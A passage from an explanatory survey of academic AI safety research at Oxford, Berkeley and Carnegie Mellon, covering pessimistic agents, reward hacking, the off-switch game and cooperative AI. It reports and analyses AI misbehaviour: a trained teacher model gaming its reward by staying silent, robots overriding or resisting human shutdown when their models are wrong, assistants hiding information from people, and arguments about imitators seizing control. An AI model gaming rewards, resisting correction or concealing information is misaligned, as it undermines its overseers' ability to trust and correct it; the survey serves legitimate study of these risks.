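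The theorem also makes no distinction between harmful and beneficial new events. An agent too cautious to cause a new kind of accident may also be too cautious to cure a disease that its mentor hasn't already cured.

Cohen and Hutter give an example that shows a third limitation. A mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads pays 1 while tails pays 0.5. They prove that however pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer will therefore become 99% sure that the coin isn't fair, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. The safety theorem still holds, because it only concerns who takes the final step toward an event. A very pessimistic agent probably leaves that step to the mentor, but it can bring the event close enough that an ordinary action by the mentor completes it. That could matter for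 disasters that build up gradually.

### Whether anyone could build it

Nobody can run the pessimistic agent on a rich set of hypotheses because tracking all their probabilities takes far too much computation. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent will benefit when researchers find good shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning.

Cohen explains in the thesis abstract that pessimistic agents need better ways to measure their uncertainty, and developed a faster method for Gaussian processes to try to provide one. With the simplest methods, doubling the data makes processing take about eight times as long, while with Cohen's it takes only a little more than twice as long. In the podcast interview, Cohen described trying to use Gaussian processes for pessimistic reinforcement learning and said something wasn't working.

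### Imitating people without guessing

The thesis also applies pessimism to imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that underestimates the probability of each action a person might take. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the person what to do.

Suppose the learner takes two hypotheses about a driver seriously. Under one, the driver turns left 80% of the time and right 20%; under the other, 50% each. The learner uses the lower figure for each action, so it turns left 50% of the time, turns right 20%, and asks the driver the remaining 30%. If an action has zero probability under either hypothesis, the learner never takes it.

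If the learner keeps the true hypothesis among those it considers, it is never more likely than the person to take any given action. Cohen and colleagues use this to bound the probability of a bad event when the learner acts, given a bound on its probability when the person acts. The result holds even in an environment that never resets, where one early mistake could change everything that follows. The learner also asks for help less and less often.

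### How an agent can exploit an imitator

After the thesis, Cohen applied this idea to language models. Developers commonly train a model to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning to improve its score on some reward. To stop the model from chasing the reward in strange ways, they penalise it for moving too far from the original predictor. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

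KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(*a*) × log(π(*a*)/β(*a*))

Here π(*a*) is the new policy's probability of action *a*, and β(*a*) is the original model's (this β is unrelated to the agent's pessimism). The penalty is infinite if the new policy sometimes takes an action that the original model would never take.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out that the original model only approximates the people it learned from. Suppose people would never press a certain button, but the model is uncertain and gives pressing it a probability of 1%. A policy that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite one from the people. A small KL penalty therefore doesn't show that the policy is close to human behaviour.

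Their main theorem concerns what happens after an unprecedented event. A good Bayesian imitator must allow that people might behave normally until the event and then pursue reward single-mindedly, because no data contradict this. An agent can exploit this with a policy that gets as close as you like to the maximum reward, while its divergence from the imitator stays below a limit that depends mainly on how simple the goal and the event are. More human data would help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and the theorem implies that this improvement is extremely slow.

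Cohen and colleagues then tested whether anything similar happens in practice. They had Mixtral, an open language model, play both a teacher and a student, and trained the teacher with a reward that measured how positive the student's replies were. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 units. Ten units is enough for a policy to always do something the original model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations.

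The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing too, and each of its silences counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Almost all of the penalty came at the start, because after a few silences, more silence was also likely under the original model. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-unit version and in 89% with the 20-unit version.

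The experiment confirms part of the theory. The agent found a simple pattern of behavior, unlike a human's, that the original model hadn't ruled out, and the penalty didn't prevent it. But a silent teacher isn't dangerous, and the experiment doesn't confirm the theory's claim that near-perfect reward-seeking is also a simple pattern.

They propose measuring divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. The imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a policy that stays close to it is at least as close to the person. No experiment supports this, because nobody knows how to build a practical version of that imitator. The paper appeared at the UAI conference in 2025.

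### Whether imitation is safe by itself

An imitator without a reward-seeking agent on top may be much safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A machine trained to imitate people would be imitating them very badly if it took over the world and allowed everyone to die. Training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from a person, so a claim that it would become so different needs a careful argument.

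They reply to six such arguments, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (who made two of them), Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In most of them, some part of the imitator develops its own goals and hijacks the imitator. In Yudkowsky's earlier argument, a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, so it may contain a part whose goal is accurate prediction. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with control over humanity, so that part would try to gain control.

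Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to learn that it can affect the outside world, because its choices have only ever influenced a computation and its job ends when the computation does. A model of the computation alone is simpler than one that also includes the effects on Earth, and it explains the past equally well.

Christiano argues that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another world are supplying its data and will insert a harmful error at a crucial moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that this hypothesis is needlessly complicated. The beings would have to pick our world out of all those they could imitate, and the predictor could specify our world directly, without including the beings.

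These replies to particular arguments are reasonable, but the starting observation has a weakness. No human has ever had the option of taking over the world, so the data show little about what a person would do with that option, and a very capable imitator might have it. The conclusion also applies only to imitators. Most language models now also learn from rewards, and Cohen and colleagues warned about this combination of imitation and reward learning.

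### Hutter's part in Cohen's work

Hutter co-wrote the papers on the pessimistic agent, the pessimistic imitator and the reward-intervention argument, as well as both later papers. Osborne, the official supervisor, co-wrote the reward-intervention paper and the one on Gaussian processes. Cohen and Hutter based the pessimistic agent on an earlier agent by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which assumes the best case to encourage exploration. An Australian Research Council grant helped pay for the work, and Leike, Carey and Hammond commented on it.

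Much of Cohen's thesis therefore continues the Canberra research under an Oxford degree. It kept the safety question, since few people would try to prove that an agent avoids undefined catastrophes unless they expected agents capable of causing them. The thesis is weaker evidence that Oxford's engineers took up the question.

### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse's thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), belongs with the theses listed at the start. In it, Skalse thanks FHI for funding the work and lists *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper of which Skalse was joint first author. Skalse has also called in public posts for safety methods with explicit, quantitative guarantees. The thesis is the second safety-motivated one that Abate supervised in the computer science department, after Fox's.

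Everitt's corrupted-reward model explained how an agent's reward could be wrong. Skalse asked when a wrong reward is still safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under a proxy, and *J*₂(π) its expected total under the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

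*J*₁(π) > *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) < *J*₂(π′)

In other words, an agent could switch from π′ to π, score better on the proxy and do worse at what people want.

A proxy reward that leaves out part of the true reward may look safe. Suppose a robot can clean the kitchen and the bathroom, only the kitchen, or neither. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, so these policies earn 2, 1 and 0. The proxy counts only the kitchen, so it gives them 1, 1 and 0. Among these three policies, switching to one with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

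But the robot may also choose at random. If it cleans both rooms 90% of the time and neither 10% of the time, it gets 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning only the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1, so the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any proxy reward can be hacked. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or, trivially, if both rank all policies in the same order, as when one is double the other. A constant proxy is safe only because it rewards every policy equally, which gives the agent nothing to optimize.

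The definition is therefore very strict. It counts a pair as hackable if a bad switch exists, even if no real training method would make that switch or the loss would be tiny. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes this strictness and applies the definition to just two policies, the one that scores best on the proxy and a trusted reference. This narrower test seems closer to what a developer needs to know. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a more practical work, cites the definition when distinguishing flawed rewards from exploitable bugs in the environment.

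### What behaviour can reveal about reward

One way to avoid a bad proxy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine infers the reward from what people do. The method also has uses unrelated to safety, such as studying animals, but Skalse writes mainly about using it to find out what a person really wants.

Behaviour often fits more than one reward. If the coast road is both the prettiest and the fastest way home, watching a driver take it every day for years won't show whether the driver likes the view or just wants to get home quickly. The difference matters when a machine has to choose between a slow scenic road and a fast ugly one. Skalse works out exactly which rewards remain possible under each of the standard assumptions about how people choose.

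Those assumptions cause the second problem, because none of them describes people accurately. Suppose someone takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 three steps later, because they discount later rewards with γ = 0.7. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is worth at most 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 to them, when it is worth 2. A machine that relied on this estimate would give up the later reward too easily on the person's behalf.

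Better psychology would reduce such errors, but Skalse argues that it will never eliminate them. The thesis therefore gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behaviour can differ from each standard assumption before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. One of the papers behind these chapters, by Skalse and Abate, won an Outstanding Paper award at AAAI in 2023. The award suggests that the wider field valued the mathematics, which would help anyone who infers goals from behaviour.

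## Berkeley: assistance games and the off-switch problem

Inverse reinforcement learning, the method Skalse analysed, usually assumes that people don't know a machine is learning from them. Someone who knew might act differently to make a preference clearer. An assistance game allows for this by treating the person and the machine as players who share the goal of getting what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

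Hadfield-Menell argues in his thesis that if designers give a system an incomplete or mistaken goal, that goal will conflict with the interests of the people the system works for. Designers can reduce this conflict, he argues, by making the system uncertain about the true goal and responsive to evidence about it. He also argues that assistance games are a good model of the problem. They are about as hard to compute as a standard planning problem for one agent, and they have solutions that ordinary preference learning misses, because the person in the game can teach the system. But some of these solutions fail badly if the person and the system misunderstand each other.

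### What an incomplete goal costs

A company that recommends content online can easily measure its advertising revenue but can hardly measure whether its users' communities are doing well. If the company rewards its system for revenue, the system may harm those communities to increase it. Hadfield-Menell works out when such a proxy leads to a loss and how large the loss can be. This result concerns where a system ends up if it keeps optimising, whereas Skalse's definition of hackability covers only whether a harmful switch between policies exists.

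The model describes the world as a list of attributes, such as revenue and community well-being, and makes four assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but omits at least one.
- The system continues until the proxy is as high as it can get.

If the system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could take resources from it to raise the proxy a little further. The harm is limited if the attribute can't fall far.

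For the loss to be unlimited, the set of achievable states at or above any given level of utility, however low, must also be compact. Here, that means no attribute can become arbitrarily high or low within the set. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility down to the given level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, this guarantee would fail for some incomplete proxy.

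The thesis gives simpler conditions that are sufficient for compactness. Utility and resource use are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and every extra unit of an attribute uses at least a minimum amount of resources. As an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resources never rises and eventually approaches zero.

For example, suppose revenue and well-being can add up to at most 0, on a scale with an arbitrary zero point, and an attribute at level *x* contributes 1 − 2⁻ˣ to utility. A system that maximises revenue moves down this table:

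| Revenue | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −30 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,022 |

The proxy works at first, so a short test would make it look good. If well-being couldn't fall below −2, the losses would stop growing at the third row. The claim about arbitrarily large losses therefore depends on how far well-being can fall, and on nobody stopping the system.

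One of the two remedies Hadfield-Menell considers is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard because the designers would have to protect a long list of things they never wrote down.

The other is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the system can waste resources, since it might ruin one attribute without improving another. But if the system wastes nothing, and the proxy covers the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources, small gains in the proxy are also gains in the person's utility. In the table, revenue is a good proxy until the second row, where the person should stop the system or change its goal.

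Much of this reasoning comes from economics. The thesis cites work by Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than rewarding them for test scores, because the reward would draw effort away from what the tests don't measure. An economist with no interest in AI could therefore find the theorem useful, although an optimiser that never stops resembles a machine more than a teacher.

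### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a small assistance game about a robot that can avoid human oversight. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth

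0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot therefore waits for the person to decide. Unlike a machine that is certain of its goal, it has no reason to disable its off switch, because it takes the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that the action was bad.

Hadfield-Menell proves that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person. It gains whenever it thinks the action it is considering could be either good or bad.

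But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.1 × 20 × *p* = 9 − 11*p*

This is less than 7 once *p* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, and the robot then overrides the person. Overriding the person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

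The robot tolerates fewer human mistakes as it becomes more confident that the action is good. If the chance of harm were 1% instead of 10%, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1*p*, so the robot would override a person with an error rate of 2%. If the robot were certain the action was good, it would override a person with any error rate above zero.

The thesis gives a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about the action's value *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

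gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and π′(*U*) is how steeply that probability rises with *U*. A correction is a choice by the person that differs from what the robot would have done. Waiting is therefore worth more when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices closely track the action's value, and less when the person often corrects the robot for no good reason.

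Filan, who was also Russell's student, pointed out to Hadfield-Menell on the podcast AXRP that a robot may eventually learn everything it can from a person's behaviour, after which it has no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences can change, which would give the robot more to learn. People arguably wouldn't need the switch if the robot had learned their goals correctly, but a robot that was very confident in the wrong goal could look much the same.

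### If the robot has the wrong model

The game assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the person might want and how well the person judges. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Carey objected that errors in such a model can remove the incentive to defer. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell's name for the basic assistance game.)

Suppose the person never makes a mistake, but the robot believes that the person errs 25% of the time. The robot calculates that waiting is worth 6.25 and acting immediately is worth 7, so it acts. The person gets 7 on average instead of the 9 they would have got if the robot had waited.

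The problem is worse if the designers leave out the possibility of harm altogether. The robot then assigns the action a value of 10 with certainty and treats any attempt to stop it as a mistake. Further evidence doesn't help, because the robot's prior rules out harm. The robot would therefore have no incentive to respect the switch when the designers had overlooked something, which is when people would need it most.

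Hadfield-Menell's thesis contains a milder version of the same problem. A robot makes coffee for someone who usually orders high-calorie drinks but sometimes orders a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot has no variable for the budget, so it treats the lighter orders as mistakes and stops making those drinks. In a formal model of such a robot, a missing feature can lead to wrong choices even with unlimited data, while irrelevant extra features only slow learning.

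One reply is to have the robot consider a much wider range of goals, so that it is less likely to leave out the true one, though the person would then have to provide more information before the robot became useful. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that a robot should weigh its own judgement against an order only if the designers have probably included everything relevant, as they might for a self-driving car. Otherwise it should obey, at least for a long initial period. He argues that obedience would be the best strategy anyway for a robot that considered enough possible goals. This again depends on the designers choosing the right range.

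Designers could also assume that people judge well. In the example, if the robot wrongly expects the person to err 25% of the time, the person loses 2. If the robot wrongly trusts a person who does err 25% of the time, the person loses only 0.75, getting 6.25 instead of 7. But if the person erred 60% of the time, they would lose 4.6 from the robot's misplaced trust.

It would help if the robot could notice that its model was wrong, but Hadfield-Menell thinks this is impossible in at least some cases. An order that makes no sense to the robot may come from someone who is confused or from someone who cares about something the robot can't represent, and behaviour alone doesn't always reveal which.

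Carey instead recommended systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works. Carey's later work at Oxford on shutdown games also makes obedience a requirement.

The objection seems correct as a warning against relying on a robot to calculate when to defer. But Hadfield-Menell presents the game mainly as a way to find out what a safe robot would have to get right, and the objection matters less for that purpose. He said on the AXRP podcast that building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would not alone meaningfully reduce existential risk, because current methods can't track the necessary uncertainty well enough.

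### Treating a reward as evidence

If designers can't write a complete reward function, a robot shouldn't take the one they write literally, but it shouldn't ignore it either, because the function contains a lot of information about what they want. In inverse reward design, the robot infers which true rewards could have led the designers to write that function as a proxy, given the environment in which they tested it.

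The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the test environment:

P(proxy | true reward, test environment) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

*V* is the average true reward a robot would earn by following the proxy there, and β measures how good the designers are at choosing. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the proxy.

For example, designers test a robot in a park that contains dirt paths, grass and pots of gold, and later send it to Hawaii, where there is lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the park, so after seeing the proxy the robot is as uncertain about lava as it was before.

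Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot away from the lava. Suppose crossing a patch of it is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and each step subtracts 1 from the total. The route across the lava takes 4 steps and the route around it takes 8. Crossing has an expected value of −4, compared with −8 for going around, so a robot that maximises expected utility crosses. In the worst case, crossing is worth −14, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around. Hadfield-Menell therefore combines inverse reward design with risk-averse planning, which resembles the worst-case reasoning of Cohen's pessimistic agent.

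The first attempt at this failed, as Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the robot's guesses about the true reward contained arbitrary constants. The worst case often depended more on these constants than on the terrain. To fix this, the designers have to choose a reference point whose value is the same under every guess, and that choice determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain.

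The method also relies on designers noticing bad behaviour during testing, and it takes a lot of computation because the robot must solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. The thesis uses approximations to make this manageable. It also extends the method to designers who write a separate proxy for each of several environments. In studies with human participants, this extension reduced the effort of designing rewards and improved the robot's performance in new environments.

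### Games in which the person teaches

Hadfield-Menell defines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a game with the following parts:

- a set of world states *s*, with probabilities for the starting state
- a set of actions *a*ᴴ for the person and a set of actions *a*ᴿ for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a set of possible goals θ, with a prior probability for each
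- a utility *U*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players try to maximise
- a discount factor γ for later utility

Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the person sees θ.

In an assistance game, a robot that infers from someone's morning routine that they want coffee tries to make sure the person gets it. This differs from imitation, where a robot that adopted the person's goals as its own might try to drink the coffee itself.

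The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one example from the thesis, a paperclip is worth *w* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *w*. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose *w* = 0.49. The best immediate choice is to make two staples, which are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. But a robot that takes this choice at face value will make 90 more staples, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 more of each, and the total is 51. The person gives up 0.02 at the start but gains about 4 overall.

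Hadfield-Menell tested this idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen goals. A simulated person demonstrated the task either by maximising immediate reward or by choosing demonstrations that would teach the robot. Teaching reduced the robot's regret, the value it lost by not knowing the goal, from 11.3 to 0.2 when the goal depended on three features of the environment, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it depended on ten.

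### The reduction to a planning problem

Games in which two cooperating agents have different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each agent may have to keep track of what the other believes about its own beliefs. Hadfield-Menell shows that CIRL avoids this difficulty because it reduces to a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that plans without seeing the whole state of the world.

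The proof uses a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not the goal θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible goal. The person, who knows the true goal, takes the action assigned to it. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the world state and the goal. With 100 world states and 10 goals, for example, the POMDP has 1,000 hidden states.

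Any pair of strategies in the original game corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator that earns the same reward. The players can therefore act optimally using the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ, along with the person's knowledge of θ, without remembering the rest of the history.

If the person has 3 possible actions and there are 10 possible goals, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at each step. The thesis shows how to avoid searching through all of them by using the fact that the person knows the goal and can choose the best action for it. A CIRL game then takes about as long to solve as a POMDP of similar size. This is a large improvement, though large POMDPs are still very hard to solve.

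Even a solved assistance game can go wrong if the person and the robot expect different solutions. Suppose the person's actions have no direct effect and serve only as signals. The person could use "left" to mean that lava is good and "right" to mean that it is bad, or the reverse. Either code works if both players use it, but a robot that expects the opposite code will do what the person doesn't want. A robot that learns from ordinary goal-directed behaviour gets less information but is less vulnerable to this error.

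### Assistants that hide information

In CIRL, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* and ask whether an assistant would ever hide information from a person whose goal it shares. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give the person strictly more information.

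They find three reasons to interfere. The first is to pass on something that only the assistant knows. Suppose someone asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only two of the five will work on their computer. The assistant knows which two but can't send a message. If the person picks at random from the full list, they have a 40% chance of getting a version that works. If the assistant removes the other three from the list, the chance rises to 100%.

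The second reason is to learn what the person wants. An assistant that will later choose between two types of computer for someone might disguise one of the machines on offer to see which type the person prefers. This helps the assistant serve the person, but only by tricking them.

The third is to make a decision easier. One of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual would say which option is better and by how much, whereas a short summary would say only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when the difference is large. In their model, someone choosing between options worth *v* and 0 picks the better one with probability

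e^*v* / (e^*v* + 1)

After reading the summary, the person expects the better option to be worth 4, chooses it about 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, the person chooses the better option only 73% of the time when the options differ in value by 1, and gets 3.86 on average, so the assistant shows the summary.

Some of these incentives disappear if the assistant has no private information or can freely send the person any message. In either case, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere. The person can also learn more by knowing the assistant's policy. For example, someone who knows that it removes only incompatible versions can infer from the short list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge interference by the whole policy in this way, it is never necessary for an optimal solution.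 They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant that shares a person's goals may also reveal its own errors. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the assistant can turn on a log that shows whether it worked. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With the log, the person runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the assistant turns the log on. By contrast, earlier research had shown that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's ratings, can create an incentive to hide error messages.

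These results make it harder to tell from behaviour alone whether an assistant is aligned. An aligned assistant may also hide something, and a misaligned one could give the same excuse for doing so.

### Making assistance games larger

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, typically with about ten possible goals. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), this is because the assistant has to plan under uncertainty about the goal, which is computationally very hard, and needs an accurate model of how people behave.

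They built an assistance game in an environment based on *Minecraft*, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person knows which house to build, but the assistant has to infer it from the person's actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The reward is 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly. Most of the assistant's changes early in training were wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games. It learns to predict rewards and the person's actions, and uses search to plan with those predictions.

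| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also reduced the number of actions real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

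Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that assistance games could eventually replace RLHF in training language models. The *Minecraft* experiment supports the theory's claims about learning a goal from someone's actions. It is weaker evidence about the off-switch problem, because an assistant that makes a mistake about a wall has little incentive to resist correction.

Another Berkeley group has studied what an assistant can be guaranteed to learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an assistant who play for *T* rounds. The person's preference can change between rounds, and the assistant sees only what the person does and the reward that follows.

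Even with only 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies. The researchers found efficient algorithms for both players that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

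Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall below the 63% mark grows at most roughly as *T*^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/4) or faster. If the players start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to strategies for the assistant, the average shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 rounds reduce the average by a factor of 10 without the shared code and 100 with it.

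The algorithms sensibly have the person change strategy rarely and the assistant adapt to each change. But real people may not follow the algorithm written for them, and a guarantee of 63% of the possible reward would be poor protection where a single mistake could be fatal.

### Other theses by Russell's and Dragan's students

Russell supervised several other students who cared about AI safety, some of them with Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who also supervised Hadfield-Menell. These students worked on different topics.

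Rohin Shah's thesis, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* (2020), stays close to assistance games. It examines what a robot can infer from a world that people have already arranged to suit themselves. For example, if a fragile vase stands unbroken in a busy room, the people who live there have probably been avoiding it. The robot can use this as evidence about their goals before it sees them do anything.

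*Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2022) covers both theory and deep learning. Its first part, on reward functions, belongs to agent theory. Different reward functions can represent the same objective, so Gleave studies which of them fit a given kind of data and how to measure the distance between two objectives. If two reward functions are close by his measure, EPIC, the policies they produce earn similar rewards even if the environment works differently. This part overlaps with Skalse's work on how much one can infer about reward from behaviour. Gleave thanks Skalse as one of the people he mentored.

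The second part is about robustness. Gleave trained adversaries to exploit weaknesses in other AI systems, and these adversaries reliably beat simulated robots and superhuman Go programs. Training the defender against such an adversary didn't solve the problem, but training it against a varied population of opponents made attacks require more compute. Programs that searched further ahead were also harder to beat. Gleave calls this his best-known work.

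Scott Emmons also worked on agent theory, for example in the paper on observation interference. Michael Dennis used ideas from game theory to generate training environments for reinforcement learning agents, work that is closer to deep learning. Filan moved furthest from assistance games, into interpretability, and studied whether trained neural networks divide into separate modules. The safety researchers Berkeley produced therefore did not form a single school of agent theory.

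### Russell's influence and MIRI's

Hadfield-Menell worked on motion planning for robots early in the PhD, so the thesis topic probably took shape at Berkeley. Its mathematics drew on earlier computer science research there and elsewhere. Russell and Andrew Ng had introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and Alan Fern and colleagues had published a model much like an assistance game in 2014.

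According to Hadfield-Menell's account on AXRP, the off-switch paper had two sources. One was MIRI's paper on corrigibility, by Soares and colleagues. The other was a response Russell kept hearing when he spoke to AI researchers about existential risk, that people could simply turn a dangerous machine off. The Berkeley researchers wanted to show why that might not work. They also changed MIRI's problem by adding a person from whose choices the machine can learn about its goal, which gives it a reason to accept being switched off.

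The published papers omitted some of the concerns behind the work. Hadfield-Menell said that CIRL was partly motivated by the limits on how well people can communicate their goals to advanced systems, which was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". Hadfield-Menell answered "not really" when asked whether the off-switch paper had convinced its critics, but thought that it and similar papers had arguably helped make the subject less taboo.

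Gleave had spent a year as a quantitative trader before Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, persuaded him to seriously consider a career in AI safety. Russell then let him spend most of his first year reading and discussing research agendas. After a series of disappointing results, Leike, by then at DeepMind, encouraged him to continue the work that led to EPIC.

Russell's role makes Berkeley a better example of the entry view than Oxford is. He was an established computer scientist who argued that the safety problem mattered and built it into his own research. The three recent papers on assistance games show that the subject is still active at Berkeley, but because Russell co-wrote all of them, they don't show whether it would continue without him.

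## Carnegie Mellon: cooperation between agents that can read or simulate each other

In an assistance game, the person and the machine want the same thing. The Carnegie Mellon research is about how agents with different goals, such as AI systems that work for rival companies, can avoid outcomes that are bad for all of them. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that such outcomes are a safety problem even when each system's goals are almost exactly right.

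In their example, two AI agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. People get the lower of the two qualities. Each agent's utility is that number plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other then does best by dropping to 5. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. The bonus is contrived, but the example shows that aligning each agent separately isn't always enough.

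### Programs that cooperate only with copies

Most of the theory starts from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which each player can cooperate by giving 3 to the other or defect by taking 1. Your own payoff is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 4 | 1 |

Game theorists usually explain cooperation by repetition, since a player who defects in one round can expect punishment in a later one. This explanation doesn't apply to a game played only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example.

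When programs can read each other's code, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can punish a defector within a single game. Moshe Tennenholtz used this program to introduce program equilibrium in 2004, and Preston McAfee had described much the same program in 1984.

Tennenholtz also proved which payoffs such programs can sustain. Some choice of strategies must produce them, and each player must get at least what they could secure if everyone else tried to minimize their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Mutual cooperation meets both conditions, but so does a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. The first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first has no reason to deviate, because the second player's program would respond by always defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about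 theorems of this kind, because they allow so many bad outcomes as well as good ones.

A more practical problem is that the two programs must match exactly, down to the spaces. Suppose two charities use AI to manage their donations, and both would gain if each gave to a shared cause instead of a local one. Their programs will probably differ, if only because each contains code about its own local cause.

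A program that checks for a simpler sign of friendliness is easy to exploit. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thinks the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.
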